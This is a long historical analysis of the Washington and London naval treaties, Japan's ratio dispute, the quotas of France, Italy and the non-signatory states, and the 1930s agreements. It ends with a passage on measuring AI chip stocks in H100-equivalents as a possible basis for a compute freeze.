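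The American stock market crash of October 1929 gave governments a stronger reason to save money. The five powers met in London in January 1930 and signed a new treaty on 22 April, reproduced on the naval weapons website NavWeaps as *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. They agreed not to lay down any replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936, except for ships that France and Italy had already been allowed to start. The Pathe Super Gazette newsreel *5 Powers Sign Naval Treaty* (1930) described this as a five-year holiday, which is about right, since the Washington treaty's holiday would have lasted until November 1931 anyway.

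The extension cancelled ten American and ten British ships scheduled in the 1922 tables. Assuming Japan took three years to build each ship, the extension also cancelled six Japanese ships. The ten American ships would have displaced 350,000 tons in total. At about $990 a ton, the average cost of the ships scrapped under the first treaty, they would have cost almost $350 million.

The three largest navies also agreed to retire nine old ships early:

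| | Ships given up | Ships left | Tons left | Share of the 1922 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Florida, Utah, and either Arkansas or Wyoming | 15 | 456,200 | 87% |
| Britain | Benbow, Iron Duke, Marlborough, Emperor of India, Tiger | 15 | 430,450 | 82% |
| Japan | Hiyei | 9 | 273,820 | 87% |

The American, British and Japanese fleets therefore reached 15, 15 and 9 ships by about the end of 1932, four years ahead of the 1922 timetable and without any of the new ships. Each navy could keep one retired ship for training, with at most three turrets, much of its armour removed, and only enough boilers for 18 knots. Japan's remaining tonnage was almost exactly 60 per cent of America's. Britain's was 6 per cent below America's, although the two navies were officially equal. Hall argues that the treaties let Britain hand naval supremacy to the United States with little friction,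 because the British could describe the change as conceding parity.

All three navies were now well under their limits, but none lost any of its quota. Under the London treaty, a power kept its right to replace a ship even if it delayed building the new one. A navy could also keep an old ship past its scheduled scrapping date until its replacement was ready.

For the United States, Britain and Japan, the treaty also set the first totals for smaller warships, which applied from the end of 1936:

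| Tons | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Cruisers with smaller guns | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 |

The powers bargained over these figures class by class instead of counting existing ships. Japan, which had demanded more than 60 per cent, got nearly 70 per cent of the American total but only 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. The United States could have eighteen heavy cruisers, three more than it expected to finish by 1935. It could swap each of the last three for 15,166 tons of light cruisers, so the negotiators treated 10,000 tons of heavy cruisers as worth about 15,000 tons of light ones.

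The London limits for cruisers and destroyers together were higher than those Hughes had proposed in 1921, by 5 per cent for the United States, 9 per cent for Britain and 16 per cent for Japan. The submarine limits were lower. Nine years of unlimited building had therefore raised the eventual ceilings only a little, but in the meantime the governments had spent a good deal on cruisers that a limit in 1922 might have prevented.

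### The expiry at the end of 1936

The 1922 treaty was to continue past 31 December 1936 unless a power gave two years' notice, which Japan did. The London limits on ships expired on the same day. The powers had agreed to meet in 1935 to negotiate a replacement, and the conference opened in London that December. The Japanese delegates walked out on 15 January 1936.

The remaining powers negotiated a third treaty, which limited the displacement and guns of individual ships. It also adopted the longer service life that Britain had proposed in 1928. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* gives this as 26 years for capital ships.

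Under the 1922 tables, the United States, Britain and Japan would have had thirteen new battleships in service by the end of 1936 and another thirteen under construction, but they had not started any of these ships. The three navies had laid down only two capital ships since Hughes's speech, the Nelson and the Rodney. All their others had been in service or under construction on the base date.

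## What 60 per cent did to Japan

The treaty fixed Japan's capital-ship tonnage at 60 per cent of America's, and for the next twelve years Japanese naval officers argued over whether this ratio protected the country or endangered it. Those who thought it dangerous eventually won control of the navy, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it was leaving the treaty.

### The case for 70 per cent

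The Japanese navy settled on 70 per cent of American strength long before the Washington Conference. The historian Sadao Asada, working from the navy's own records, traces the doctrine to about 1907 in a study included in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994). Japanese planners expected to fight close to home against an American fleet that had just crossed the Pacific. They assumed that the attacker would need a fleet at least 50 per cent stronger than the defender's.

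If Japan has a fraction r of American strength, the American margin is 1/r − 1:

- At r = 0.70 the margin is 43 per cent, which is too small for an attack.
- At r = 0.67 it is 50 per cent.
- At r = 0.60 it is 67 per cent, which is more than enough.

The dividing line was therefore at two thirds, and the American offer put Japan below it. The treaty totals allowed the United States fifteen ships of the largest size and Japan nine. A tenth Japanese ship would have reduced the American margin to exactly 50 per cent. The 70 per cent share Japan wanted would have come to ten and a half ships, one and a half more than the treaty allowed.

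American planners used much the same rule. In October 1920 Tokyo obtained a copy of a confidential American war plan. From such reports the Japanese naval staff gathered that the Americans wanted at least a three-to-two advantage before crossing the Pacific. No ratio could satisfy both navies, because any ratio that made an American attack feasible also made Japan's defence inadequate.

The rule was rough, and officers disagreed about how much distance weakened a fleet. In 1927 the American admiral Hilary Jones told Japanese delegates that even a 50 per cent ratio would practically give Japan parity in its home waters.

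### Why the count did not produce it

Existing strength could not yield 70 per cent because the Japanese navy had based that figure on what it needed in a war. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and chief delegate, admitted this to Hughes and Balfour on 2 December 1921. *Memorandum of Conversation*, Pell's 1936 State Department record, quotes the minutes, in which Katō said Tokyo had worked out the ratio "some time ago". A press statement attributed to him in November had asked for slightly more than 60 per cent because of Japan's geographical position. Hughes replied, in a telegram to Tokyo that the U.S. State Department later published, that a larger share based on "general assumptions of national needs" would lead back to competitive building.

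The counts described earlier put Japan at 55 to 60 per cent of American strength when older ships were left out. A cable of 29 November 1921 in Papers Past reported that the various American tests gave between 45 and 60 per cent. Hughes gave no credit for ships not yet begun, so a navy with ambitious plans but few hulls on the slipways did badly under his rule, even if it had the yards to carry out those plans.

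### The two Katōs

The delegation's chief naval expert was Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji, who was not related to the minister. Both men believed Japan could not match American industry, but they drew opposite conclusions.

Tomosaburō thought the First World War had shown that a navy was only as strong as the industry and trade behind it, so Japan should keep a peacetime fleet it could afford. In February 1919 he told a budget committee of the Diet that if Japan tried to compete with the United States, it was "a foregone conclusion that we are simply not up to it". He regarded avoiding war with America through diplomacy as the essence of national defence. The National WWII Museum credits him with seeing that limits would also help Japan by making the Americans reduce their own fleet.

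Kanji argued that the United States could turn its wealth into warships once a war began, so it could manage with a modest fleet in peacetime. Japan could not, so it needed a large fleet on the first day and a quick victory. He also held that a sovereign state was entitled to equality, which made 70 per cent a concession by Japan.

Kanji was probably right about how a war would develop, but his argument does not show that Japan would have had a stronger fleet without a treaty. American factories could outbuild Japan in peacetime as well as in wartime if Congress paid for the ships, so his case depended on Congress refusing.

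Tomosaburō was "dumbfounded" by Hughes's speech, according to Asada, but decided at once that Japan had to accept the plan. He overruled Kanji, who secretly tried to send his dissent to the naval staff in Tokyo. Tomosaburō had already cabled his deputy through a private channel and secured the approval of the government and of Fleet Admiral Tōgō Heihachirō, hero of the war with Russia. The civilian government had its own reasons to agree. Ambassador Warren reported that the foreign minister told the Privy Council that Britain, France and the United States would stand together and that Japan must not be isolated.

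In exchange for accepting 60 per cent, Tomosaburō obtained a ban on new fortifications on most of the Pacific islands. He feared that the concession would otherwise "rankle in the minds of the Japanese people". In December an Australian Press Association cable reported that protesters in Japan had distributed a pamphlet called "Punish America" and that the Asahi newspaper had attacked the delegates for not insisting on 70 per cent.

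Asada writes that on the day Japan accepted the ratio, Kanji shouted in tears that for him war with America started now. Some historians doubt parts of this portrait and think he worked more closely with the minister over the 70 per cent demand. But by the next conference he was the ratio's leading opponent.

### If the race had gone on

Japan's plan for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers would have remained expensive after all sixteen were built. *Images in Perspective* (Graffagna 1984) says the planners of 1907 wanted every ship to be less than eight years old. Japan would therefore have had to complete two new capital ships every year, indefinitely, which was as many as the navy minister said the yards could build. Under the treaty's twenty-year replacement rule, a fleet of nine needed a new ship only about every two years.

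The American economy could support a naval race far more easily than Japan's. Hall notes that by 1913 the United States had a larger share of the world's manufacturing capacity than Britain and Germany combined, and on modern estimates its economy was about six times the size of Japan's in 1920. If the powers had shared out capital ships in proportion to national output, Japan would have had two or three for America's fifteen. To keep three fifths of the American fleet at similar costs, Japan had to spend between three and four times as large a share of its income on ships as the United States did.

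If building had continued, Japan's gain or loss would have depended on which ships each government finished. The table below uses the tonnages in the American proposal and leaves out the older ships the three navies were going to scrap. It assumes that the eight ships Japan had not begun would have matched the average size of its other new ships.

| Ships finished | US tons | Japanese tons | Japan's share |
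|---|---|---|---|
| All the American programme, only the Mutsu in Japan | 1,119,000 | 334,000 | 30% |
| Every ship that either side had laid down | 1,119,000 | 506,000 | 45% |
| Both programmes in full | 1,119,000 | 919,000 | 82% |
| Three American battleships, every ship laid down in Japan | 598,000 | 506,000 | 85% |
| Treaty limits | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |

Japan would have reached 82 per cent only if the Americans had stopped building after their sixteen ships and waited about four years for Japan to catch up. The last scenario before the treaty limits is more realistic, because Congress was reluctant to pay and Tomosaburō had given up on the full Japanese programme.

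Without a treaty, then, Japan might have had anything from 30 to 85 per cent, depending largely on a foreign legislature. Tomosaburō accepted a guaranteed 60 per cent. He also avoided the risk of a much larger gap in tonnage. If each side had finished the ships it had laid down, the American fleet would have been 613,000 tons larger than Japan's, almost three times the 210,000-ton gap that the treaty allowed. His choice seems the better one for a poorer country facing a richer rival, although Japan probably gave up some chance of a higher share.

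### The strength Japan actually had

After the scrapping, Japan had 57 per cent of American capital-ship tonnage, and the London treaty of 1930 brought it to 60. Japan did better in smaller warships, whose numbers the Washington treaty did not limit. By 1930 Kanji could point out that Japan's auxiliary fleet was 74 per cent the size of the American one, and its heavy cruiser fleet more than 80 per cent.

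Japan was entitled to about 722,000 tons of warships, or 65 per cent of the 1,117,000 allowed to the United States, counting the capital ships each navy kept, the aircraft carriers it could build and the London limits for smaller warships. The American total was therefore 55 per cent larger than Japan's, just over the margin Japanese planners thought an attacker needed.

The United States then failed to build all the ships it was allowed. In May 1930 Representative Fred Britten introduced a bill to bring the navy up to treaty strength by 1936. It provided for 240,100 tons of carriers, light cruisers, destroyers and submarines, over a third of the total tonnage that the treaties allowed for carriers, cruisers, destroyers and submarines, at a cost of more than $500 million. Congress took no action on it and, according to Andrade, also adjourned without passing a smaller bill costing $90.6 million.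 In the autumn of 1930 the navy judged that it was weaker relative to Britain and Japan than at any time since 1921.

President Herbert Hoover opposed a large building programme too. In September 1931, less than a week before the Japanese army attacked in Manchuria, the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee told reporters after meeting Hoover that there was no need to build to treaty strength because no wars were in sight.

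In 1928 a Japanese navy committee under Vice-Admiral Nomura Kichisaburō concluded that the Washington treaty was "on the whole advantageous". The committee reasoned that Japan was so much weaker industrially that it gained by holding the Americans and the British to fixed limits. Even so, the committee insisted on 70 per cent in smaller ships.

Kanji could fairly reply to anyone who pointed to American neglect that Congress could start building again in any year, and that the London treaty allowed the United States to expand its cruiser fleet while Japan had nearly used up its quota. The Americans had also stopped using existing strength as their rule by the time it would have helped Japan. At Geneva in 1927 the Japanese proposed counting existing ships and authorised programmes, which would have given them just over 70 per cent of American auxiliary strength, but the Americans insisted on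 the ratio. Japan was equally selective, since it had argued from need in 1921 and turned to existing strength once that favoured it. But Japan was the smaller power, and the rule that had limited it in 1921 did not help it later.

### The treaty faction and the fleet faction

Tomosaburō became prime minister in June 1922 and remained navy minister for most of the following year. He wanted civilians to be able to serve as navy minister, and he wanted the Naval General Staff, which planned operations, to be firmly under the ministry. Kanji, by then the staff's vice-chief, absolutely opposed allowing civilian ministers. Tomosaburō was ill with cancer and died in August 1923, before he could carry out either reform.

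The army and navy staffs also rewrote the national defence policy and consulted him only after they had agreed on it. The new policy, of February 1923, made the United States the main hypothetical enemy of both services and predicted that because of American policy in Asia "sooner or later a clash with our Empire will become inevitable". Within a year of signing the treaty, Japan had officially adopted Kanji's view of America while carrying out Tomosaburō's agreement.

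Two informal groups formed around their ideas. The treaty faction held many senior posts in the Navy Ministry, where officers dealt with budgets and diplomacy. The fleet faction was strongest in the General Staff and among officers at sea. Kanji became commander of the Combined Fleet in December 1926 and tried to make up for the ships Japan lacked with relentless night exercises. In August 1927 four cruisers collided on a moonless night, with 120 casualties. He told his commanders that the navy had put all its energy into such drills since accepting the ratio.

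The fleet faction had already shown at Geneva that summer how little it would concede. Admiral Saitō Makoto, who led the delegation, provisionally accepted 65 per cent of British strength in cruisers and destroyers, with equality in submarines. His advisers calculated that this gave Japan 68.7 per cent overall, and his chief naval adviser urged Tokyo to accept. The navy's vice-minister, Ōsumi Mineo, refused and ordered the delegates to withdraw the offer. The conference broke up before the Americans and the Japanese had to confront each other.

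### The 1930 fight over cruisers

By 1930 Kanji was chief of the Naval General Staff. He and his officers wanted heavy cruisers and large submarines to wear down an American fleet during its crossing, before the main battle near Japan. For the London conference, the cabinet approved three demands, and the eventual treaty met them unevenly:

| Japan's demand | What it got |
|---|---|
| 70 per cent of American tonnage in smaller warships overall | 69.75 per cent |
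| 70 per cent in heavy cruisers | 60 per cent, but about 72 per cent until 1936 |
| 78,000 tons of submarines | 52,700 tons, the same as the United States |

Japan temporarily got more than 70 per cent in heavy cruisers because the Americans promised not to complete the last three of their eighteen while the treaty was in force. The American senator David Reed and Matsudaira Tsuneo, Japan's ambassador in London, worked out the compromise in March. Wakatsuki Reijirō, the former prime minister who led Japan's delegation, thought it gave Japan the substance of what it had asked for.

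The naval officers disagreed, because the overall percentage was the demand they cared about least. The submarine limit was a third below what they wanted, and Kanji said it would hamper the capture of the Philippines and patrols as far as Hawaii. According to a telegram from the American ambassador, Castle, he told Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi that Japan had already surrendered parity by accepting 70 per cent, the minimum for its security. In London a finance ministry official brought up the cost of a naval race, and Rear-Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, threatened to hit him.

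At an audience on 27 March 1930, the emperor told Hamaguchi to conclude the treaty quickly in the interest of world peace. His government's instructions to accept reached London on 1 April, and the delegates signed three weeks later. Kanji's supporters claimed that the cabinet had violated the emperor's right of supreme command, the constitutional doctrine that kept military operations outside civilian control. Opposition politicians made the same charge. An assassin shot Hamaguchi in November, and he died the following year.

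The treaty faction had won the vote but lost control of the navy. Ōsumi became navy minister in 1933 and forced out or retired early several of the senior officers who had defended the limits, including Vice-Minister Yamanashi Katsunoshin and Hori Teikichi, who had helped Hamaguchi get the London treaty through.

### Parity and the notice of withdrawal

In July 1930 Japan's senior military council told the emperor that the navy opposed continuing the London treaty beyond 1936, although he had tried to get an assurance that the navy would not commit Japan before the next conference. So the navy's leaders had decided to leave the treaty before the army moved into Manchuria, and more than four years before the government announced that Japan would leave.

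By then they had also begun to ask for more than 70 per cent. A navy committee had suggested in 1923 that Japan should open the next talks by demanding parity and settle for 80 per cent, but the ministry kept to 70 per cent. In the 1930s the fleet faction made parity the official demand. The Americans, who had two oceans to defend, and the British, who had an empire, refused. Equal fleets would have left the Americans no margin for a Pacific offensive. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty at the close of 1936.

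The new race went as Tomosaburō had expected. By late 1941 Japan had built up to about 70 per cent of American naval tonnage, but its planners expected the share to fall to about half in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944 as new American ships entered service. This is an imperfect test of his judgement, because Congress ordered many of those ships partly in response to Germany's conquest of France in 1940. But it does show that Japan could not have kept the share the treaty had guaranteed once Congress was willing to pay for more ships.

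### How much the ratio was to blame

Japan's Naval General Staff already considered the United States the most likely enemy by 1918, before the ratio was set, because of Japanese expansion in China and Siberia, American efforts to contain it, and discrimination against Japanese immigrants in California. The army began the war in Manchuria, and the treaties did not limit armies. Andrade attributes the attack there to the army's wish to weaken civilian government and to the distress of the depression. Allowing Japan another one and a half battleships would not have changed either.

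Some of the navy's discontent came from the limits themselves rather than from Japan's share. The Naval Academy admitted fewer than a fifth as many cadets in 1922 as the year before. Three of the young officers involved in the murder of Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi on 15 May 1932 came from the classes most affected by the cuts. A 70 per cent quota would still have required Japan to abandon most of its building programme and shrink its officer corps.

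The ratio mattered most inside the navy, where it gave Kanji a grievance any officer could understand and a number to repeat at every conference. Andrade judges that the London treaty was a major factor in tipping the balance toward the militarists. Officers who wanted a larger share than the other powers would grant could get it only by ending the treaty.

A ratio of 70 per cent in 1922 might not have satisfied the treaty's opponents in the Japanese navy. Kanji believed in parity from the start and later decided that 70 per cent was not enough, so he would probably have kept objecting. But in the 1920s the navy rejected a proposal to demand 80 per cent and held to 70, which suggests that most of its officers would have accepted that ratio. If the treaty had allowed Japan another one and a half battleships, Kanji might have had far fewer followers by 1930. Hughes could not have offered this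 without abandoning the rule that each power's share was based on its existing fleet, and France, which had laid down no new battleships during the war, was waiting to ask for the same exception.

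## France, Italy and the states outside the treaty

In December 1921 France asked for a larger fleet than Japan's. Douglas gives the French demand as 3.5 on the scale that put the United States at 5, the same 70 per cent that Hughes had refused to Japan. At the treaty's tonnages, this would have been 367,500 tons, or ten and a half ships of the largest size. The French navy had not finished a battleship in five years. France settled for less than half the tonnage it had asked for, and Italy got the same amount as France.

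France and Italy had fewer modern ships on the base date than they wanted to have later. So did Spain, the Soviet Union, Germany and several South American states, which were not part of the naval talks.

### What the war did to the French and Italian fleets

When war broke out in 1914, France had five battleships of the Normandie class under construction. Italy laid down four of the Francesco Caracciolo class in 1914 and 1915. Both governments stopped construction because they needed the steel and workers for the war on land. Based on the ages in the treaty's replacement tables, neither navy had completed a capital ship since 1916, while the United States had completed six in the same period.

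France and Italy each kept ten capital ships under the treaty, but some were too old to matter. The replacement tables include only seven French and six Italian ships, all dreadnoughts, a type that navies had built since 1906 and armed with a full set of the heaviest guns. The next table compares the two fleets with the finished ships the United States was to keep under the November plan, with the American navy set at 5.

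| What counts | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| All ten ships that each kept | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Dreadnoughts only | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Dreadnoughts only, with unfinished American ships at half their size | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Share in the treaty | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Part credit, the rule that Hughes used against Japan, would have left France at about 1.0. Half credit for the five suspended hulls, at about 25,000 tons each, would have raised it to 1.4, though they were an old design and the yards had done little work on them since 1914. The treaty gave France almost exactly the share that comes from counting only finished dreadnoughts, the kind of count that Hughes had refused Japan. The delegates may not have calculated the French figure this way.

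Italy did better still, because it insisted on equality with France. Its quota of 175,000 tons was about a third larger than the combined tonnage of its six dreadnoughts, one of which, the Leonardo da Vinci, was a wreck. The ship had blown up and sunk at Taranto in 1916, and the navy had raised the hull but never repaired it.

The Americans could fairly tell the French that their offer was good. A 40 per cent cut, which the American delegation claimed the other three navies were taking, would have left France with about 97,000 tons of dreadnoughts, less than the tonnage of three new ships.

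### The exceptions in the treaty

The quota was only part of the allowance. Neither country had to scrap anything when the treaty came into force, so by the figures in Foreign Relations of the United States France could keep about 217,700 tons for the time being, well above its limit. France and Italy also got several other concessions:

- Each could lay down new ships in 1927, 1929 and 1931, while the other three were still observing the naval holiday. France's oldest dreadnoughts would be only 14 in 1927, so the rule against starting a replacement before the old ship was 17 did not hold them back either.
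- Each could put thicker armour and larger guns, up to 16 inches, on its existing ships.
- Each could have 60,000 tons of aircraft carriers, which is 2.2 on the 5:5:3 scale.
- Each could divide its tonnage among ships as it liked, provided that none exceeded 35,000 tons. Italy's table has 45,000 tons starting in 1932, which had to mean at least two smaller ships.

The other powers gave up little by accepting these terms. The French and Italian quotas together made up about a fifth of the five-power total, and neither country had money for battleships in the 1920s. Neither laid down a capital ship in 1927 or 1929. The London treaty of 1930, as printed by NavWeaps, let each keep the right to build the 70,000 tons it could have laid down in those years.

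The 1.67 share that France accepted would have given it 30,000 tons of submarines, against 90,000 for the United States. This was less than the 54,000 tons set for France in October by the US Navy Department's preferred plan. Admiral de Bon of the French delegation called 90,000 tons the absolute minimum for any navy that wanted a submarine force. His colleague Albert Sarraut argued that submarines were the best defence for a country without a large battle fleet, and that France had a special claim to them after its sacrifice in capital ships.

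Balfour asked whom the French submarines were meant to fight and got no answer that satisfied him. Roosevelt had already concluded that the Americans should secure the capital ships and let submarine tonnage "go, pass by the board". France had argued that because it had accepted a small quota in one class of ship, it should not face any quota in another.

### Building and selling for other navies

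The states outside the treaty had no quotas, but most of them bought their large warships from yards in the five signatory countries, so the treaty regulated those yards.

No yard in the five treaty countries could build a warship for an outside state that was larger or more heavily armed than the treaty allowed its own members. The yard's government had to tell the other four powers promptly when the contract was signed and when the keel was laid, and to give them the ship's size and dimensions. An outside state could still order as many battleships as it could pay for, but its rivals would soon know about each order.

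Another article barred a power at war from taking over a warship that its yards were building for another state. In August 1914 Britain had seized two battleships that its yards had built for the Ottoman Empire. Without the article, a power could have built battleships for a friendly state outside the treaty and kept them when war came.

The ban on selling or giving warships to foreign navies hurt small states most. Greece had bought two old American battleships in 1914, and without the ban many more would have come on the market after 1922. The US Navy got about $94,000 each for the twenty-four ships and hulls it sold for scrap. A small navy would surely have paid more than that for a working battleship. The ban made sense, because ships that Hughes had removed from one navy would otherwise have ended up in another, but it also closed the cheapest way for a latecomer to catch up.

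### The Rome meeting of 1924

Some outside states wanted to be included from the start. The Netherlands asked the Washington delegates for a large submarine allotment, possibly 45,000 tons, half the American limit. Roosevelt recommended postponing the request. Italy's Carlo Schanzer, by contrast, objected that five navies could not settle the future of the submarine for all the others.

In 1922 the League of Nations Assembly recommended a conference of all states, including those outside the League, to extend the treaty's principles to states that had not signed. The League's Council agreed early in 1923 but left open whether to invite non-members. In March a British minister told the House of Commons that any such step was premature until all five signatories had ratified the treaty (Hansard, 1923).

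By then the League's Assembly had also proposed that European states cut their military spending to the 1913 level. The commission that examined the idea preferred limits based on each state's needs. Its *Report of the Temporary Mixed Commission for the Reduction of Armaments* (League of Nations, 1923) objected that some states had been spending roughly what their security required in 1913 and others had not, and that the war had changed Europe too much for any pre-war figure to serve. It added that a base year taken from a time of tension would fix armaments at the level that tension had produced. All three objections also apply to November 1921, which fell in the middle of a building race, though Hughes had partly met the last one by cutting the fleets before he froze them.

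Limits on ship size were easier to extend than tonnage quotas. In 1923 the American republics, meeting at Santiago, recommended that their governments adopt the limits of 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, but did not recommend quotas. A state with two old battleships gives up almost nothing by promising never to build one of 40,000 tons, and its neighbours make the same promise.

Naval experts from sixteen states met in Rome on 14 February 1924 to prepare the wider conference. According to Time, they discussed the navies of the Soviet Union, Spain, Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Greece, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and the Netherlands. They met in private, so the figures below come from press reports, which differ slightly. Most are from the Auckland Star's *Conference on Naval Strength* (1924).

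| State | What it asked for | What the experts were ready to give (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 400,000 or 490,000 tons | 110,000, by one report |
| Spain | 105,000 tons | 80,000 or 83,000 |
| Argentina, Brazil, Chile | Not reported | 80,000 each |
| Sweden | Its existing tonnage | 60,000 |
| Netherlands | An increase | 26,000 |
| Denmark | An increase | 18,000 |
| Norway | An increase | 16,000 |
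| Greece | Equality with Turkey | Equality with Turkey |

The League's naval experts had drafted a convention that set limits strictly by the status quo, but most of them attached a note pointing out how unequal the resulting fleets would be. Only Sweden was content with this rule, and at Rome the experts gave way to one state after another. Brazil and Chile were to scrap old ships and start on 35,000 tons of new ones three years later, in 1927, the same year as France and Italy. Greece's claim depended on the Turkish fleet, but Turkey had no delegate there.

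The Spanish figure of 105,000 tons equals exactly three battleships of the largest size, while 80,000 would have allowed only two. The Spanish delegate withdrew when he failed to get the third, and published a statement explaining why. The meeting still ended with an official declaration that it had been unanimous, which the Hawera & Normanby Star's *Naval Conference* (1924) describes as hard to reconcile with the reports of quarrels.

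The Soviet Union claimed much more, 400,000 tons according to two reports and 490,000 according to the Auckland Star. Even the lower figure is larger than Japan's quota, and larger than France's and Italy's together. Time reported that the Soviet delegate, Admiral Behrens, a former officer of the Tsar's navy, said limits were all right for the United States, England and Japan. His government argued that Russia faced four seas and needed a fleet in each, or it would be weaker than Sweden in the Baltic. According to a Dutch newspaper summarised in Warshipsresearch's *Soviet Union wanted to have larger tonnage for building battleships* (2016), the other delegates wanted to hold the Soviet Union to 110,000 tons.

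The argument from four seas has some basis. Russia's ships in the Pacific were not enough to fight Japan, so it sent another fleet round the world and lost it in 1905. But 100,000 tons in each sea went well beyond the stated need, since it would have given Russia far more in the Baltic than Sweden's 60,000. Behrens also wanted all states to close the Baltic and the Dardanelles to foreign warships. That would have met much of the same need without any Soviet ships, which suggests that he was opening a negotiation. The conference declined to deal with the Soviet fleet at all.

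The League's Council decided in June that the differences were too fundamental for the planned conference and sent the question back to the Assembly. Britain was among the governments that saw no point in asking the admirals to try again. The League of Nations Union (1924), a British society that supported the League, wrote in its magazine that most states disliked the Washington principle. Like Hughes, it expected arguments based on need never to end.

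The principle of existing strength had suited powers that wanted to stop an arms race, but Spain and Norway were not in one. A freeze would have saved them no planned spending and would have committed them for years to a position they considered too low. The five powers did not need their signatures either, and the failure did the treaty little harm, because none of the ten navies laid down a battleship until the Soviet Union did in 1938.

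### Germany's 35 per cent

The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany much more harshly, allowing it six old battleships, six light cruisers, twelve destroyers, twelve torpedo boats and no submarines. A replacement battleship could not exceed 10,000 tons. At the largest sizes allowed, the whole fleet would total about 108,000 tons. The victors set these limits to keep Germany weak and did not base them on German strength at any date.

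In 1929 the German navy laid down the Deutschland as one of the replacements, nominally a 10,000-ton ship but with 11-inch guns. Any gun wider than 8 inches made it a capital ship under the Washington treaty, which Germany had not signed. It outgunned any cruiser built to the Washington limits, and few battleships were fast enough to catch it. France answered in December 1932 by laying down the 26,500-ton Dunkerque, the first capital ship that any of the five powers had started since the Nelson and the Rodney. Italy laid down two 35,000-ton ships in 1934. Both countries were using tonnage that the treaty had reserved for them for 1927 and 1929, and they did so because of the Deutschland, a ship built outside the treaty.

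In 1935 Britain negotiated directly with Germany, whose delegation was led by Joachim von Ribbentrop. The U.S. State Department's *The Anglo-German Naval Agreement, June 18, 1935* dates the London talks from 4 to 22 June. In notes exchanged on 18 June, the two governments agreed that Germany's total tonnage would never exceed 35 per cent of the combined tonnage of the British Commonwealth's navies. The British note, printed in NavWeaps' *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs*, called this a permanent relationship. Germany could have up to 45 per cent of the Commonwealth's submarine tonnage, and an equal amount if it decided that circumstances required it. Germany commissioned its first new submarine eleven days after the exchange of notes.

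Thirty-five per cent of the British ships and limits under the existing treaties was about 388,000 tons, between three and four times the fleet Versailles allowed Germany. The same share of Britain's 525,000-ton limit for capital ships was 183,750 tons. Germany, which had almost no modern ships in 1921, now had a larger capital-ship quota than France or Italy, two of the victors.

Germany got its agreement with Britain by starting to build. Spain had asked for three battleships at a meeting of experts and left without an agreement, but Germany was already rearming in breach of Versailles, and Britain preferred a limit that Germany accepted to one that it was ignoring. That was a reasonable view in June 1935, but it meant that Britain had approved the breach without France, whose security the Versailles limits were meant to protect. British officials said that the agreement would stand whatever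 the other powers thought of it.

The limit also differed in form from Washington's, which set fixed tonnages that stayed the same whatever other countries built. Under the 1935 notes, every 100,000 tons that Britain added to its fleet, for instance to match Japan, entitled Germany to another 35,000. Britain had guaranteed its proportional lead over Germany, but its lead in tons would grow only if it kept building.

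The British government hoped that the notes would make a general naval treaty easier. The naval conference met in London six months later. Davis (1936), who had led the American delegation, told a Senate committee in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* that every naval power at the conference except Britain and the United States had refused to renew the old limits and ratios. He blamed the rigidity of the Washington system. France and Italy were among those that refused. It is hard to say how far the German agreement influenced them, but a French minister would have had trouble defending a limit of 175,000 tons at home while Germany was entitled to more.

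In 1939 Germany renounced the 1935 Anglo-German Naval Agreement, claiming that Britain had removed its basis by a policy of encirclement (WW2DB, *Memorandum from the German Government denouncing the Anglo-German Naval Agreement*). Britain replied that the agreement was permanent and that neither side could end it alone (WW2DB, *Memorandum from His Majesty's Government Replying to the German Memorandum*). Unlike the Washington treaty, the agreement had no exit clause, so Germany left without warning.

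### The Soviet agreement of 1937

Britain also approached the Soviet Union, which had belonged to none of the earlier treaties. *Soviet Navy*, a press cable from Moscow in May 1936, reported the conditions for an agreement that the Soviet writer Karl Radek had set out in the newspaper Izvestia. Japan would have to conclude a similar treaty with Britain, and the Soviet fleet in the Far East would have to stay out of any agreement. Radek argued that, after Japan had abandoned the treaty system, his government could neither limit that fleet nor give information about it. He added that the collapse of naval limits elsewhere obliged the Soviet Union to rebuild its navy.

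Britain and the Soviet Union signed their agreement on 17 July 1937, the same day that Britain signed a second one with Germany. The Soviet Union had dropped its condition that Japan accept a similar treaty, but it kept its Far Eastern fleet out of the exchange of information. The agreement limited the size and guns of individual ships but not total tonnage, so the Soviet Union, which had asked for 400,000 tons at Rome, could now build as much as it could afford. A year after signing, it laid down a battleship of about 59,000 tons.

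## What a freeze on AI chips would count

Hughes could list in one short document every ship that the three largest navies were to keep or scrap. AI chips number in the millions, and a single chip may be owned by one company, used by another and located in a country where neither is based. Like the delegates in 1921, governments that wanted to freeze chips at existing strength would need a unit of measurement, a base date and a rule for chips not yet delivered. They would also have to decide which country each chip counts toward, a question that hardly arose with battleships.

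### The unit

A chip stock is all the AI chips that a state or firm holds at a given time. Simply adding up chips would mislead, because a new one can do many times the work of an old one. Researchers therefore convert them into H100-equivalents, after the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is a public database from a research organisation that follows trends in AI. Its compilers take the peak number of 8-bit operations (calculations on numbers eight binary digits long) that a chip can do each second and divide it by the H100's figure. As a formula:

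H = n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + …

H is the stock in H100-equivalents, each n is the number of chips of one model, and the r multiplying it is that model's speed relative to the H100. Google's seventh-generation TPU, a chip it designs for itself, has an r of about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

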